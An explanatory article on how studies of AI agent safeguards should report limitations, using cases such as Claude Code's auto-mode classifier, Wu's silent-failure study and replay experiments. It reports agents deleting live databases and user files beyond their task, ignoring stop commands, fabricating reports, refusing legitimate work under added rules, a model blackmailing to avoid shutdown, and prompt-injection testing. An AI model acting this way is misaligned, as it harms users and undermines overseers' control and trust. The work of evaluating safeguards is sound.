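# Reporting limitations in empirical evaluations of AI agent safeguards

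## Studies of agent safeguards and the job of a limitations section

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task with some autonomy. It may run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Some of these actions cause harm, so the people who build and run agents add safeguards. These are any measures meant to prevent, block or catch an agent's failures, such as rules, permission checks, monitors and audits. Researchers and companies now publish studies of how well safeguards work, and in the limitations section they explain how their conclusions could be wrong.

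### A coding agent with a blocking check

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Given a request in ordinary language, it reads a project's files, edits the code and runs shell commands. It originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

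In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. Reading a file or editing code inside the project needs no check. Shell commands and web requests go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the bare command but none of the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, it checks again, reasoning in writing before it decides. When it refuses a command, the agent is told of the refusal and instructed to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and consults the user.

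The classifier is the safeguard in this example. The harness is the software, instructions, tools and permissions around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, *How good is your harness?* found that picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model. A deployment is one agent system in use in one setting, with its own model, harness, users and period. Claude Code as used by Anthropic's engineers is therefore a different deployment from Claude Code in a bank with tighter permissions and users who phrase their requests differently.

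A failure is an agent action or output that breaks a criterion stated in the study. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only local copies. Under the criterion "no irreversible action beyond what the user authorised", this attempt is a failure even if the classifier blocks it, but under "no data lost" a blocked attempt is not a failure, so the second criterion gives a lower failure count for the same work.

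A silent failure is one that occurs while every automated indicator looks normal. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems look plausible enough for users to overlook them. This is a perspective article and does not estimate how common such failures are.

### Counting hits and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and let through 17% of the dangerous actions. To see what those rates mean in use, suppose an agent issues 100,000 commands, of which 100, an invented number, are dangerous.

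| | Dangerous command | Harmless command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks it | 83 (true positives) | 400 (false positives) |
| Classifier allows it | 17 (false negatives) | 99,500 (true negatives) |

Recall, the share of real failures that the safeguard found, is 83 out of 100, or 83%. Precision, the share of reported failures that are real, is 83 out of 483, or about 17%. The classifier classifies about 99.6% of all commands correctly, but a check that allowed every command would be correct about 99.9% of the time.

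Precision also depends on the share of commands that are dangerous. If 1,000 of the 100,000 commands were dangerous, the same classifier would block 830 of them and about 396 harmless ones, for a precision of 68%. Precision measured in a test where the researchers chose that share therefore cannot be carried over to live use, and Anthropic reports the two error rates instead.

Researchers who study a live system can usually fill in the top row of such a table, because someone can review 483 alerts. For the bottom row, they know only the total of 99,517 unflagged cases, meaning actions that no detector marked as a failure. Until someone checks these cases, researchers don't know that 17 of them are failures, so they can't calculate recall.

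### Kinds of study

A benchmark scores agents on a fixed set of tasks, which makes them easy to compare. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, used 72 scenarios containing hostile text meant to take over the agent, and ran each one ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models that ran in auto mode. But the testers had built their own browser tools, so the results don't cover the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) raises a wider concern about scoring only the final outcome, since agents can behave in ways that stop a high score from reflecting real ability.

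A case study follows one live deployment over time and examines each failure in depth. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) follows a personal assistant for eight weeks. Incident collections cover many organisations in less depth. Their compilers gather reports, often from public sources, and sort them by cause. They can include only incidents that someone noticed, recorded and released. Among the earlier collections Wu reviews, one covers 101 cases of slow-running hardware at 12 to 14 institutions, and another covers 156 severe incidents in services that run AI models.

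In a shadow deployment, the safeguard evaluates live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a company-style release process in which every new policy starts this way, on a sample of real traffic, and can block only after it passes. Wu (2026) later used the method on the same personal assistant in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, to test a detector for fabricated reports. On its first run, the detector raised a false alarm over star ratings that legitimately repeated from entry to entry. Wu fixed the fault the same day, and the detector then raised no alarms during a 26-day shadow period or 12 days in live mode. Calculating precision with no alarms means dividing by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined rather than 100%.

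A developer's report comes from the company that makes the safeguard. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding session in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command. This is a planted failure, inserted deliberately to see whether it is found, so the right answer is known in advance. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Few outsiders could run an experiment this large, but the company also decides which results to publish.

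### Four kinds of validity

The standard vocabulary for doubts about a study comes from experimental social science. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. It belongs to the conclusion and never to the method, so one experiment can support one claim well and another badly. They distinguish four kinds:

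- Construct validity is the soundness of the step from what the researchers measured to the concept they name in their conclusion.
- Internal validity is the soundness of the claim that the safeguard, and nothing else, caused the difference in outcomes.
- External validity is the soundness of the claim that the effect holds for other people, settings, versions of the safeguard and measures.
- Statistical conclusion validity is the soundness of the claim that safeguard and outcome vary together at all, and by the amount stated.

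Anthropic's experiment with planted commands does well on two of these. The people and the classifier judged identical commands, so a difference in the commands cannot explain the gap, and a split of 800 to 6 is far beyond chance. Construct validity remains open because the testers' own code was never at stake, so one altered request in a paid session may not represent "manual review". External validity also remains open because developers who guard their own production systems might not do as badly.

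An effect found in one setting can be smaller in another. Bit by Bit's *4.4.1 Validity* gives an example from outside AI. Showing households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours' cut consumption by 5% in a study of 300 Californian homes, but by 1.7% when utilities tried it on 600,000 households.

Whether a limitation concerns internal or external validity can depend on what the paper claims, so stating the claim matters more than choosing the right category. Suppose a benchmark cuts agents off after a set amount of text. If the paper presents the score as the agent's underlying ability, the cut-off threatens internal validity. If it presents the score as that of a particular model in a particular harness under that text limit, the cut-off bears on external validity, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes.

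### What a limitations section is for

A threat to validity is a specific reason why a study's conclusion might be wrong or might not carry over. A limitations section identifies which conclusions face such threats, in which direction each could be wrong, and by how much. STROBE, a checklist for observational studies in medicine, already asks authors to discuss the direction and magnitude of any potential bias. EQUATOR Network's *19. Limitations*, which explains this item, reports that when researchers surveyed authors who had published in *The Lancet*, the authors named important weaknesses that their articles had left out.

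Software research also has the opposite problem of long lists of limitations that are not specific to the study. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that if authors list generic problems such as model bias or randomness without tying them to a design choice, reviewers cannot tell which risks applied. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) asks authors to report both the threats they addressed and those that remain, and to say how likely the remaining ones are to affect the results.

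A useful limitations entry for Anthropic's 17% miss rate would explain how the selection of test cases may bias it. The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An action that looked approved to the employee will often be classified as approved too, so the true miss rate is probably higher than 17%.

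Estimating the size of the error requires an assumption, which researchers can state. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses. If another 26 dangerous actions had gone unnoticed, and the classifier would have allowed them all, the miss rate would be 35 out of 78, or 45%. Chance also adds uncertainty, and for nine misses in 52 a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Readers learn more from these figures than from the equally true statement that "the sample was small and may contain bias."

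### Wu's study of silent failures

Wu's June 2026 study is a good test of these ideas because its author is candid and its evidence is unusually detailed. Wu is an independent researcher who owns and operates a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that connects to WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, several of which use language models to summarize notes and news and send Wu the result. At the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) and 827 further checks.

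Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, had a period when something was wrong but all automated indicators stayed green, and ended in a full postmortem (a written reconstruction of what happened and why). Twenty-two incidents qualified. Each postmortem had to include a diagram of the whole causal chain, drawn before anyone attempted a fix, and identify separately what set the failure off, what spread it, and what hid it.

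In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error message. A logging bug then stored that message where the next step expected summaries of notes. The model, which had been instructed to find themes, read the error codes and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and no test failed.

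The 22 failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted them by mechanism. Eight came from missed operational steps or blocked diagnostic tools, five from errors that a layer of the software suppressed, four from wrong design assumptions, four from fabrication of the Hugging Face kind, and one from a quirk of the operating environment. People found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing that it looked odd. Unit tests found almost none, but Wu says this is partly by definition, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. In a retrospective review of 15 of the incidents, the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none, while those added since would stop 13 from recurring.

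Wu lists five threats to validity. On construct validity, Wu acknowledges that other observers might disagree about whether two or three incidents were "silent", so the reader at least knows roughly how many classifications are in doubt. On internal validity, Wu and an AI collaborator, who together operated the system, classified the incidents themselves, without independent annotators or any measure of agreement. They also reconstructed the first two postmortems after the fact. Wu partly defends the classification by arguing that each class drives an automatic scanner whose findings are objective. However, a scanner can show that a kind of fault exists in the code but not that it caused a given incident. The other three threats concern the single deployment, the failures nobody saw, and the AI's part in the analysis.

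The list omits statistical uncertainty. Seventy per cent of 22 incidents is about 15, and even if the 22 were a random sample of all such failures, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 84%.

The study covers one system, on one operating system, with one pair of operators, over eight weeks. Wu therefore treats the frequencies as a description of this case, and suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator, since Wu had set aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as a user would. With a less careful reader, the human share would probably fall and more failures would go undetected, because the tests would not catch the ones the reader missed.

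The study could include only failures that someone had noticed, so those that went unnoticed the longest are missing (in statistical terms, the durations are right-censored). The 70% is therefore a share of the failures found, and the total is unknown. The October follow-up gives an example. On 28 September 2026, Wu discovered that two jobs had been saving empty notes and reporting success for about five months, 327 notes in all. The problem therefore began around late April, within the period of the June study, but is not among the study's 22 incidents.

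The last threat is the AI's own role. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped to build the assistant and its defences, co-wrote the postmortems, compiled the figures and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Strictly, self-analysis means that an AI system, or another instance of the same model, analyses failures the system produced. Wu's study is a borderline case. Other models, chiefly from the Qwen3 family, power the assistant and wrote the fabricated digests, but Claude had helped to write the software through which the errors reached them. Claude therefore helped to judge its own work, which creates a risk of bias. Wu discloses the arrangement on the title page and offers the public repository as the main check, since anyone can use it to recount the tests, dates and audit results. Recounting does not test the judgements about why each failure happened. Those judgements need independent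 review by people or systems that neither built the safeguards nor gain from the result, which the study did not have.

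## Stating the claim and testing whether the safeguard made the difference

A limitation only makes sense in relation to a stated claim, so the first step is to write the study's main claim in one sentence. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether written rules drawn from past failures make a coding agent behave better. Their main result was that adding the rules to Claude Code 2.1.19 with Claude Haiku 4.5 cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7% on 100 programming tasks, each with one planted problem. A run was abnormal if, for example, the agent went beyond the task, damaged the project or reported results it had no evidence for.

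### Recording what the claim covers

Alongside that sentence, authors should record the model version, harness, permissions, period, unit counted, denominator and planned analyses, because changing any of them can change the result.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects evidence that an agent's results depend on its harness. On one set of 50 app-building tasks, the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Safety results can vary even more. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside a test's scope could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), which covers 14 model-harness pairings, the ranking of models by safety also changed between harnesses.

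Gertler and colleagues want authors to record permissions and sandboxing separately. A sandbox is the technical boundary around what the agent's code can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside that boundary need approval. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete files there that it should have left alone, and readers of a record that mentions only a "security layer" could not tell which protection was missing. If an agent can edit its own tools and settings, the record should give its configuration at the start and end of the run and every material change in between.

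The size of the measured effect also depends on the unit counted. Dai and Wang ran each task three times with the rules and three times without. Abnormal behaviour fell from 207 to 80 of 300 runs, a cut of 61%, but from 74 to 36 of 100 tasks, a cut of 51%. Repeated runs of one task tend to turn out alike, so 300 runs of 100 tasks carry less information than runs of 300 different tasks would. Dai and Wang allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their confidence intervals.

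Researchers can test an agent again in seconds for a few pence, so they can easily try many set-ups and publish the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring (the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate), varying choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Under the proposed template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the number of prompts tried in development, and the rule for handling refused or malformed responses. They can still report analyses they thought of later if they label them exploratory.

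### Four claims and the evidence for each

Studies of safeguards make four kinds of claims, each stronger than the last. The examples below use Wu's personal assistant, with invented figures for rate and effect.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: these failures happened | The assistant sent its owner four fabricated reports | Records from which someone else can confirm each case |
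| Rate: they happen this often here | One report in 200 was fabricated | The total number of reports, and a check of those that nobody flagged |
| Effect: the safeguard reduces them | The new checks halved the number of fabricated reports | Comparable runs with and without the safeguard |
| Transfer: it will do so elsewhere | The checks would work on other assistants | The same comparison in other deployments |

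One well-documented case is enough to support a claim that a failure occurred, but someone has to confirm that the failure was real. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, gave AI models logs of a simple board game and asked them to choose guardrails for the playing agent. Every move in the logs was legal. In 15 of 60 runs, the models switched on a guardrail against a violation that had never occurred, and one model accounted for 11 of the 15. This happened only when the logs contained a harmless repetition that resembled a rule from familiar board games. The number of guardrails added therefore does not show how many failures occurred.

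People often confuse whether a behavior can occur with how often it occurs. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers kept closing off an AI model's harmless options until blackmail was the best way left to avoid being shut down. The result showed that models could resort to blackmail under those conditions, but many news stories left the conditions out. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that for safety the right question is "how likely is it, and under what conditions this becomes more likely".

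A rate also depends on how hard people looked for failures. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recorded 118 failures by agents working in one personal repository over about six weeks. Outdated documentation made up 48 of them, or 41%, but 35 of the 48 came from one day when two AI audits searched the whole repository. Without that day, the share is 13 of 83, or 16%. Both figures are shares of recorded failures, and calculating the number of failures per task would require a count of tasks.

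### What Wu's audit can show

In Wu's review of the first 15 incidents, the earlier checks prevented none, though two incidents would have produced some early warning. The newer checks would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the earlier checks failed because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

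The audit's result of 0 of 15 cannot support a claim about prevention, because the study included only silent failures and so excluded any that the checks had stopped. If 100 faults arose and the checks stopped 85, the study would contain the other 15, and the audit would count 0 of 15 as prevented. The count would be the same if only 15 faults arose and the checks stopped none. Wu points out this selection effect for unit tests, but attributes the audit's zero to the missing kinds of check. The audit does show that the checks had gaps, mostly in areas nobody had considered.

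To measure prevention, Wu would need a set of faults chosen without regard to whether the checks caught them. The set could consist of planted faults or of all faults introduced during the period, including those stopped before release.

The 13 of 15 figure is a judgement about events that have not happened. The people who made it had also written the checks, many of them in response to these incidents, so a high score was likely. Better evidence comes from Wu's practice of deliberately breaking the system to see whether each check fires. This exposed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months while reporting success. In a separate exercise, Wu injected 16 faults, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added new checks in response to the exercise, so the final score describes checks already fitted to the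 test.

Wu also reports no recorded recurrence of any problem for which an automatic scanner exists. But the longest failure in the study went undetected for 60 days, slightly longer than the period the study covers, so a problem could have recurred without anyone knowing.

### Replaying failures with and without the fix

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi directly tested claims about the effects of safeguards, on a small scale, in a repository of text files and small Python scripts for one person's job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. The three agent tools that edit it daily read a shared rule file at the start of each session and load further instruction files, called skills, for particular kinds of task. Other safeguards are code. A guard inspects each shell command and blocks destructive ones, and 17 checks examine every commit (a saved set of changes) before the repository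 accepts it. An AI also checks for outdated documentation each month.

The owner's policy was to add a rule or a check whenever an agent made a mistake that could recur. Nothing removed old ones automatically, and the rule text roughly tripled in six weeks, even after a manual clean-up. The guard's log could not show whether the older fixes were still needed. Over 74 sessions the guard blocked 13 of 19 commands for deleting whole folders, but the log does not record how many of those deletions would have done harm. At other times the guard blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command.

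Hassanzadeh Aliabadi therefore replayed five past failures. Each replay used two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Both had the same neutral commit message, so the agent could not use the project's history to tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy. All 30 runs together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

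| Past failure | Fix | Failures without fix | Failures with fix | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts after adding a skill | Commit check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | The check rejected the commit and the agent corrected the counts |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The agent read the newest entry first even without the rule |
| Using an em-dash in a cover letter | Commit check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The agent wrote no em-dash, so the check had nothing to reject |
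| Wiping unsaved notes with a destructive reset | Command guard | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | The agent never issued the command, so the guard did not act |
| Greatly overestimating running time | Written rule | No result | No result | The agent declined the task in all six runs |

Only the outdated counts returned. If the check made no difference, the three failures were equally likely to fall on any three of the five completed runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and only one puts every failure in the copy without the check, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. This is the smallest value that three runs against two can produce, so the experiment could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold however well the check worked.

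The missing run also shows why authors should decide in advance which runs count toward the denominator. In that run the agent declined the task because a separate rule required it to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. Counting it as a run without the failure would change the result to 0 of 3 and the p-value to 0.05, even though the check had done nothing in that run. The best evidence for the check comes from the other two runs, where it rejected the first commit and printed the faulty lines with the correct number, and the agent then fixed them. The check worked in those runs, but two runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often it would work.

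### Reading a zero

Three runs without the failure are far too few to conclude that newer models no longer make the mistake. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in three runs is (1 − *p*)³. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs would therefore be absent from all three 86% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)³ equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. It takes 29 runs without a failure to bring this bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

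Hassanzadeh Aliabadi acknowledges that three runs cannot show that a failure is gone, and presents the results as exploratory. The title, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, is a stronger claim than the data support. Of the three failures that did not return, only the reversed decision was tested by removing a written rule and then putting the agent in the situation the rule was for. Both copies kept the written ban on em-dashes, so replaying that failure could have shown only what the commit check added to the ban.

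The replay never tested the guard against destructive resets, so it gives no evidence of how often the guard stops a reset command. It gives only weak evidence of how often the agent issues one. The guard's benefit depends on both rates. A researcher could measure how often the guard works by sending it the command directly in a disposable copy. Such a test can find faults that many uneventful replays would miss. This guard, for example, failed to recognise a reset command when certain options came before the word "reset".

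The commit check did act in a smaller test on other models. Claude Sonnet 5 put an em-dash in one letter, the check rejected it, and the agent removed the dash. The written rule about running time had no visible effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. Three runs per condition are too few to rule out a large benefit.

### Separating the safeguard from chance and side effects

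Agents behave differently from run to run, so a successful run after a fix does not prove that the fix worked. The task might have succeeded on a second attempt without it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. Rerunning the tasks without guidance repaired 6.90% of the failures, more than either of two methods that gave the agents feedback.

A failed run may succeed when resumed even without a repair, and *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) subtracts this spontaneous recovery. In this benchmark, an AI model tries to repair a failed run by replacing one of the agent's actions. The software restores the simulated business system to the moment before that action, makes the replacement, and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement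 minus the success rate with the original action. The best of the 13 models tested scored 51.3 percentage points.

An average difference can also hide harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent doing simulated household tasks after the harness had shown it outdated information. They continued each run from the same point with and without a fresh look at the surroundings. An immediate fresh look raised the success rate over 106 tasks by 6.6 percentage points, rescuing 17 tasks but spoiling 10 that would have succeeded without it. When the agent's information had been correct all along, the fresh look rescued two tasks and spoiled six.

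Xiao and colleagues also tested why the fresh look helped. As a control, they carried it out on a separate set of tasks but hid what the agent would have seen. This still rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full version rescued, so most of the benefit did not depend on the new information, even though that was the obvious explanation.

Dai and Wang tested each condition in 300 runs, using tasks kept separate from those used to write the rules. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop in abnormal runs, which has a 95% interval of 33.0 to 51.7 percentage points. However, with the rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, compared with none without them. The share of runs in which it finished all the legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%. That fall could be due to chance, but the interval also includes a loss of 17 points. The share of runs that succeeded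 on every criterion still rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

Two doubts remain about what caused the reduction in abnormal behaviour. The three reviewers could see from the logs which runs had the rules. They agreed closely before discussing their differences, but they could still have shared a bias if they all expected the rules to help. The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant rules of similar length. This matters because an earlier study that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites found that randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules that people had selected. The evidence that adding the rules reduced abnormal behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that the lessons in them did.

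### Reporting executed counterfactuals

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for explanations of why agents fail. In many studies, a person or an AI model reads the record of a finished run and names the cause. Reading alone cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Under the proposed standard, researchers would restore the agent's situation partway through the run, change only the suspected cause in the history the agent sees, and let the agent continue.

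The change might correct an earlier error, insert one, attribute the same words to a different source, or replace the history with neutral text of equal length. Authors would report the results for each case they explain, or they could use an estimation method they had validated on cases with real interventions and report its error. They would also publish a "replay certificate", a measurement of how often the restored situation behaves like the original when nobody changes anything.

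Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran an experiment that shows why the certificate is needed. They saved 24 situations in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies matched the saved data exactly and agreed with one another in all 24 situations. But they departed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault.

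The final grade never changed, so the fault may not matter to a study that uses only final grades. A fixed script made the decisions in this experiment, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change an AI model's behaviour.

Although the proposal concerns an agent's history, the same method suits safeguards. Researchers can restore one situation, continue it both with and without the safeguard, and report how faithful the restoration was. Exact repetition may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, they could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. When exact repetition is impossible, they recommend running many continuations per condition and setting in advance how far the restored runs may differ from the original ones. They have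 not yet carried out a full study to this standard.

### Objections to replay

A faithful copy of the files does not recreate all the conditions of the original failure. The failures that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed had occurred with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, another agent tool, but the main replay used Claude Sonnet 5.5. A failure may not have recurred because models had improved, or because Sonnet 5.5 was never prone to it.

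The reconstructed request may also omit whatever triggered the failure, such as a misleading remark earlier in a long session. To check this, evaluators can run the request on the original model without the fix, if that model is still available. If the failure does not recur after a reasonable number of runs, the request probably lacks the trigger and cannot show whether the fix is needed.

The computer's clock caused the most visible problem. The copies of the repository came from earlier dates, but the agents read the current date, 19 October, and concluded that old deadlines were close. The rule about deadlines led Sonnet 5.5 to decline 7 of its 30 tasks, including all six on running time. Sonnet 5 declined all six of its running-time tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash declined three of six. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends setting a false system clock in future replays.

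The choice of failures also limits the conclusion. Of the 118 recorded failures, 61 had led to a new or edited rule or a code change. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi picked five that had a clear triggering task and a self-contained fix. Failures that build up over a long session or needed several changes to fix are harder to replay, and the five cases do not show whether the fixes for such failures are still needed.

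## Generalising from one deployment or one test environment

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays showed that a commit check worked in one person's repository. A company that wants to adopt the check needs to know how it would perform with other users, tasks and permissions, which further replays in the original repository cannot show. The same limitation applies when researchers have tested a safeguard only in a simulated environment.

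### What a single deployment can establish

At PocketOS, a coding agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It used an access token that was meant for managing domain names but also permitted destructive operations on the live system. The agent deleted the live database and every backup on the same storage volumes in about nine seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 695 documented incidents.

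This case proves that such a deletion can happen. It was possible because the token allowed far more than the task needed and nobody could have reacted in nine seconds. We cannot estimate from one case how many other agents hold such tokens, or how often an agent that holds one does damage with it.

Robert Yin's *Case Study Research and Applications* (2018), the standard textbook on case studies, separates two kinds of generalisation. In statistical generalisation, researchers sample a defined population and estimate a quantity for all of it, with a margin of error. In analytic generalisation, they use a case to develop or test a theory, which applies wherever its conditions hold. Yin compares a case to an experiment and warns against treating the case as a sample of one.

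One theory from the PocketOS case might be that an agent can do damage far outside its task when its credentials permit more than the task needs and nobody has to approve the command. Yin would test this by replication. In a literal replication, researchers study another case with the same conditions and expect the same result. A case involving Amazon's Kiro agent comes close. The agent was working on a bug with the high-level permissions of an engineer. It changed a live system without the required sign-off from two people, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In a theoretical replication, researchers change a condition that matters and expect a different result for a reason stated beforehand. For example, the PocketOS deletion should have failed if the token had covered only domain names, and anyone can test that in a disposable copy of the system.

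Yin's argument does not justify applying a single case's percentages to other systems, though authors sometimes do so after writing that the case "generalises analytically". Wu's single assistant can support a theory of how error messages turn into false reports, but the figure of 70% of failures found by people describes only that assistant. A theory is also of little use unless it states the conditions under which it holds, because readers need to check whether their own deployments meet them.

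### Why more sessions do not replace more deployments

Suppose researchers want to estimate an agent's average failure rate across many deployments. Sessions from the same deployment tend to have similar outcomes, as repeated runs of one task do, because they share users, permissions and a harness. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between deployments. It ranges from 0, where the deployment makes no difference, to 1, where every session in a deployment has the same outcome.

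If researchers take *m* sessions from each deployment, the variance of their estimate is larger than it would be with the same number of independent sessions. The factor by which it grows is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 10 deployments, 500 sessions in each and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. Dividing the 5,000 sessions by 10.98 gives an effective sample size of about 455.

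With a ρ of only 0.02 and an average failure rate of 5%, the failure rates of individual deployments have a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3 percentage points. Rates of 2% in one deployment and 8% in another would therefore both be unremarkable. Treating the 5,000 sessions as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 4.4% to 5.6%, whereas an effective sample size of 455 gives 3% to 7%.

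The table applies the same formula to other ways of collecting data, again with ρ = 0.02.

| Deployments | Sessions in each | Total sessions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 46 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 455 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,678 |

Adding 4,500 sessions to a single deployment adds about as much information as four independent sessions, while adding 500 sessions from a second deployment doubles the information. The effective sample size of one deployment for this purpose cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 50, however long the researchers watch it.

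With only one deployment, researchers cannot estimate ρ because they cannot measure variation between deployments. Their data are equally consistent with failure rates that are the same in every deployment and with rates that differ widely. Statistical software will still report a narrow interval, such as 4.4% to 5.6% for 250 failures in 5,000 sessions, but this at best describes the failure rate in that deployment during that period.

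Researchers with only one deployment can take a value of ρ from similar studies, or show how their result changes with the value they assume. One deployment provides at most as much information as 100 independent sessions if ρ is 0.01, and 20 if it is 0.05. Even with many deployments, the formula assumes that the researchers sampled them at random from the population they want to describe. Ten teams that volunteered at one company are not a random sample.

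Testing each deployment with the safeguard on and off largely cancels out differences in the underlying failure rate between deployments. The safeguard's effect may still vary between deployments, and measuring how much requires testing it in more of them.

### How the configuration changes a failure

Wang and colleagues give reasons to expect such variation. They took their 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, and grouped them into 12 kinds of failure. In 453 incidents a person took part at every step, and in the other 242 the agent worked alone between points of human involvement. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on the deployment's configuration as well as on the model.

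A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until it had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. An alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent deleting her inbox and sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. She lost more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and ended the process. Google's Antigravity agent wiped a whole drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. A visible list of pending deletions, a working remote stop, or recoverable deletion would probably have limited the harm in these cases, even if the models had made the same mistakes.

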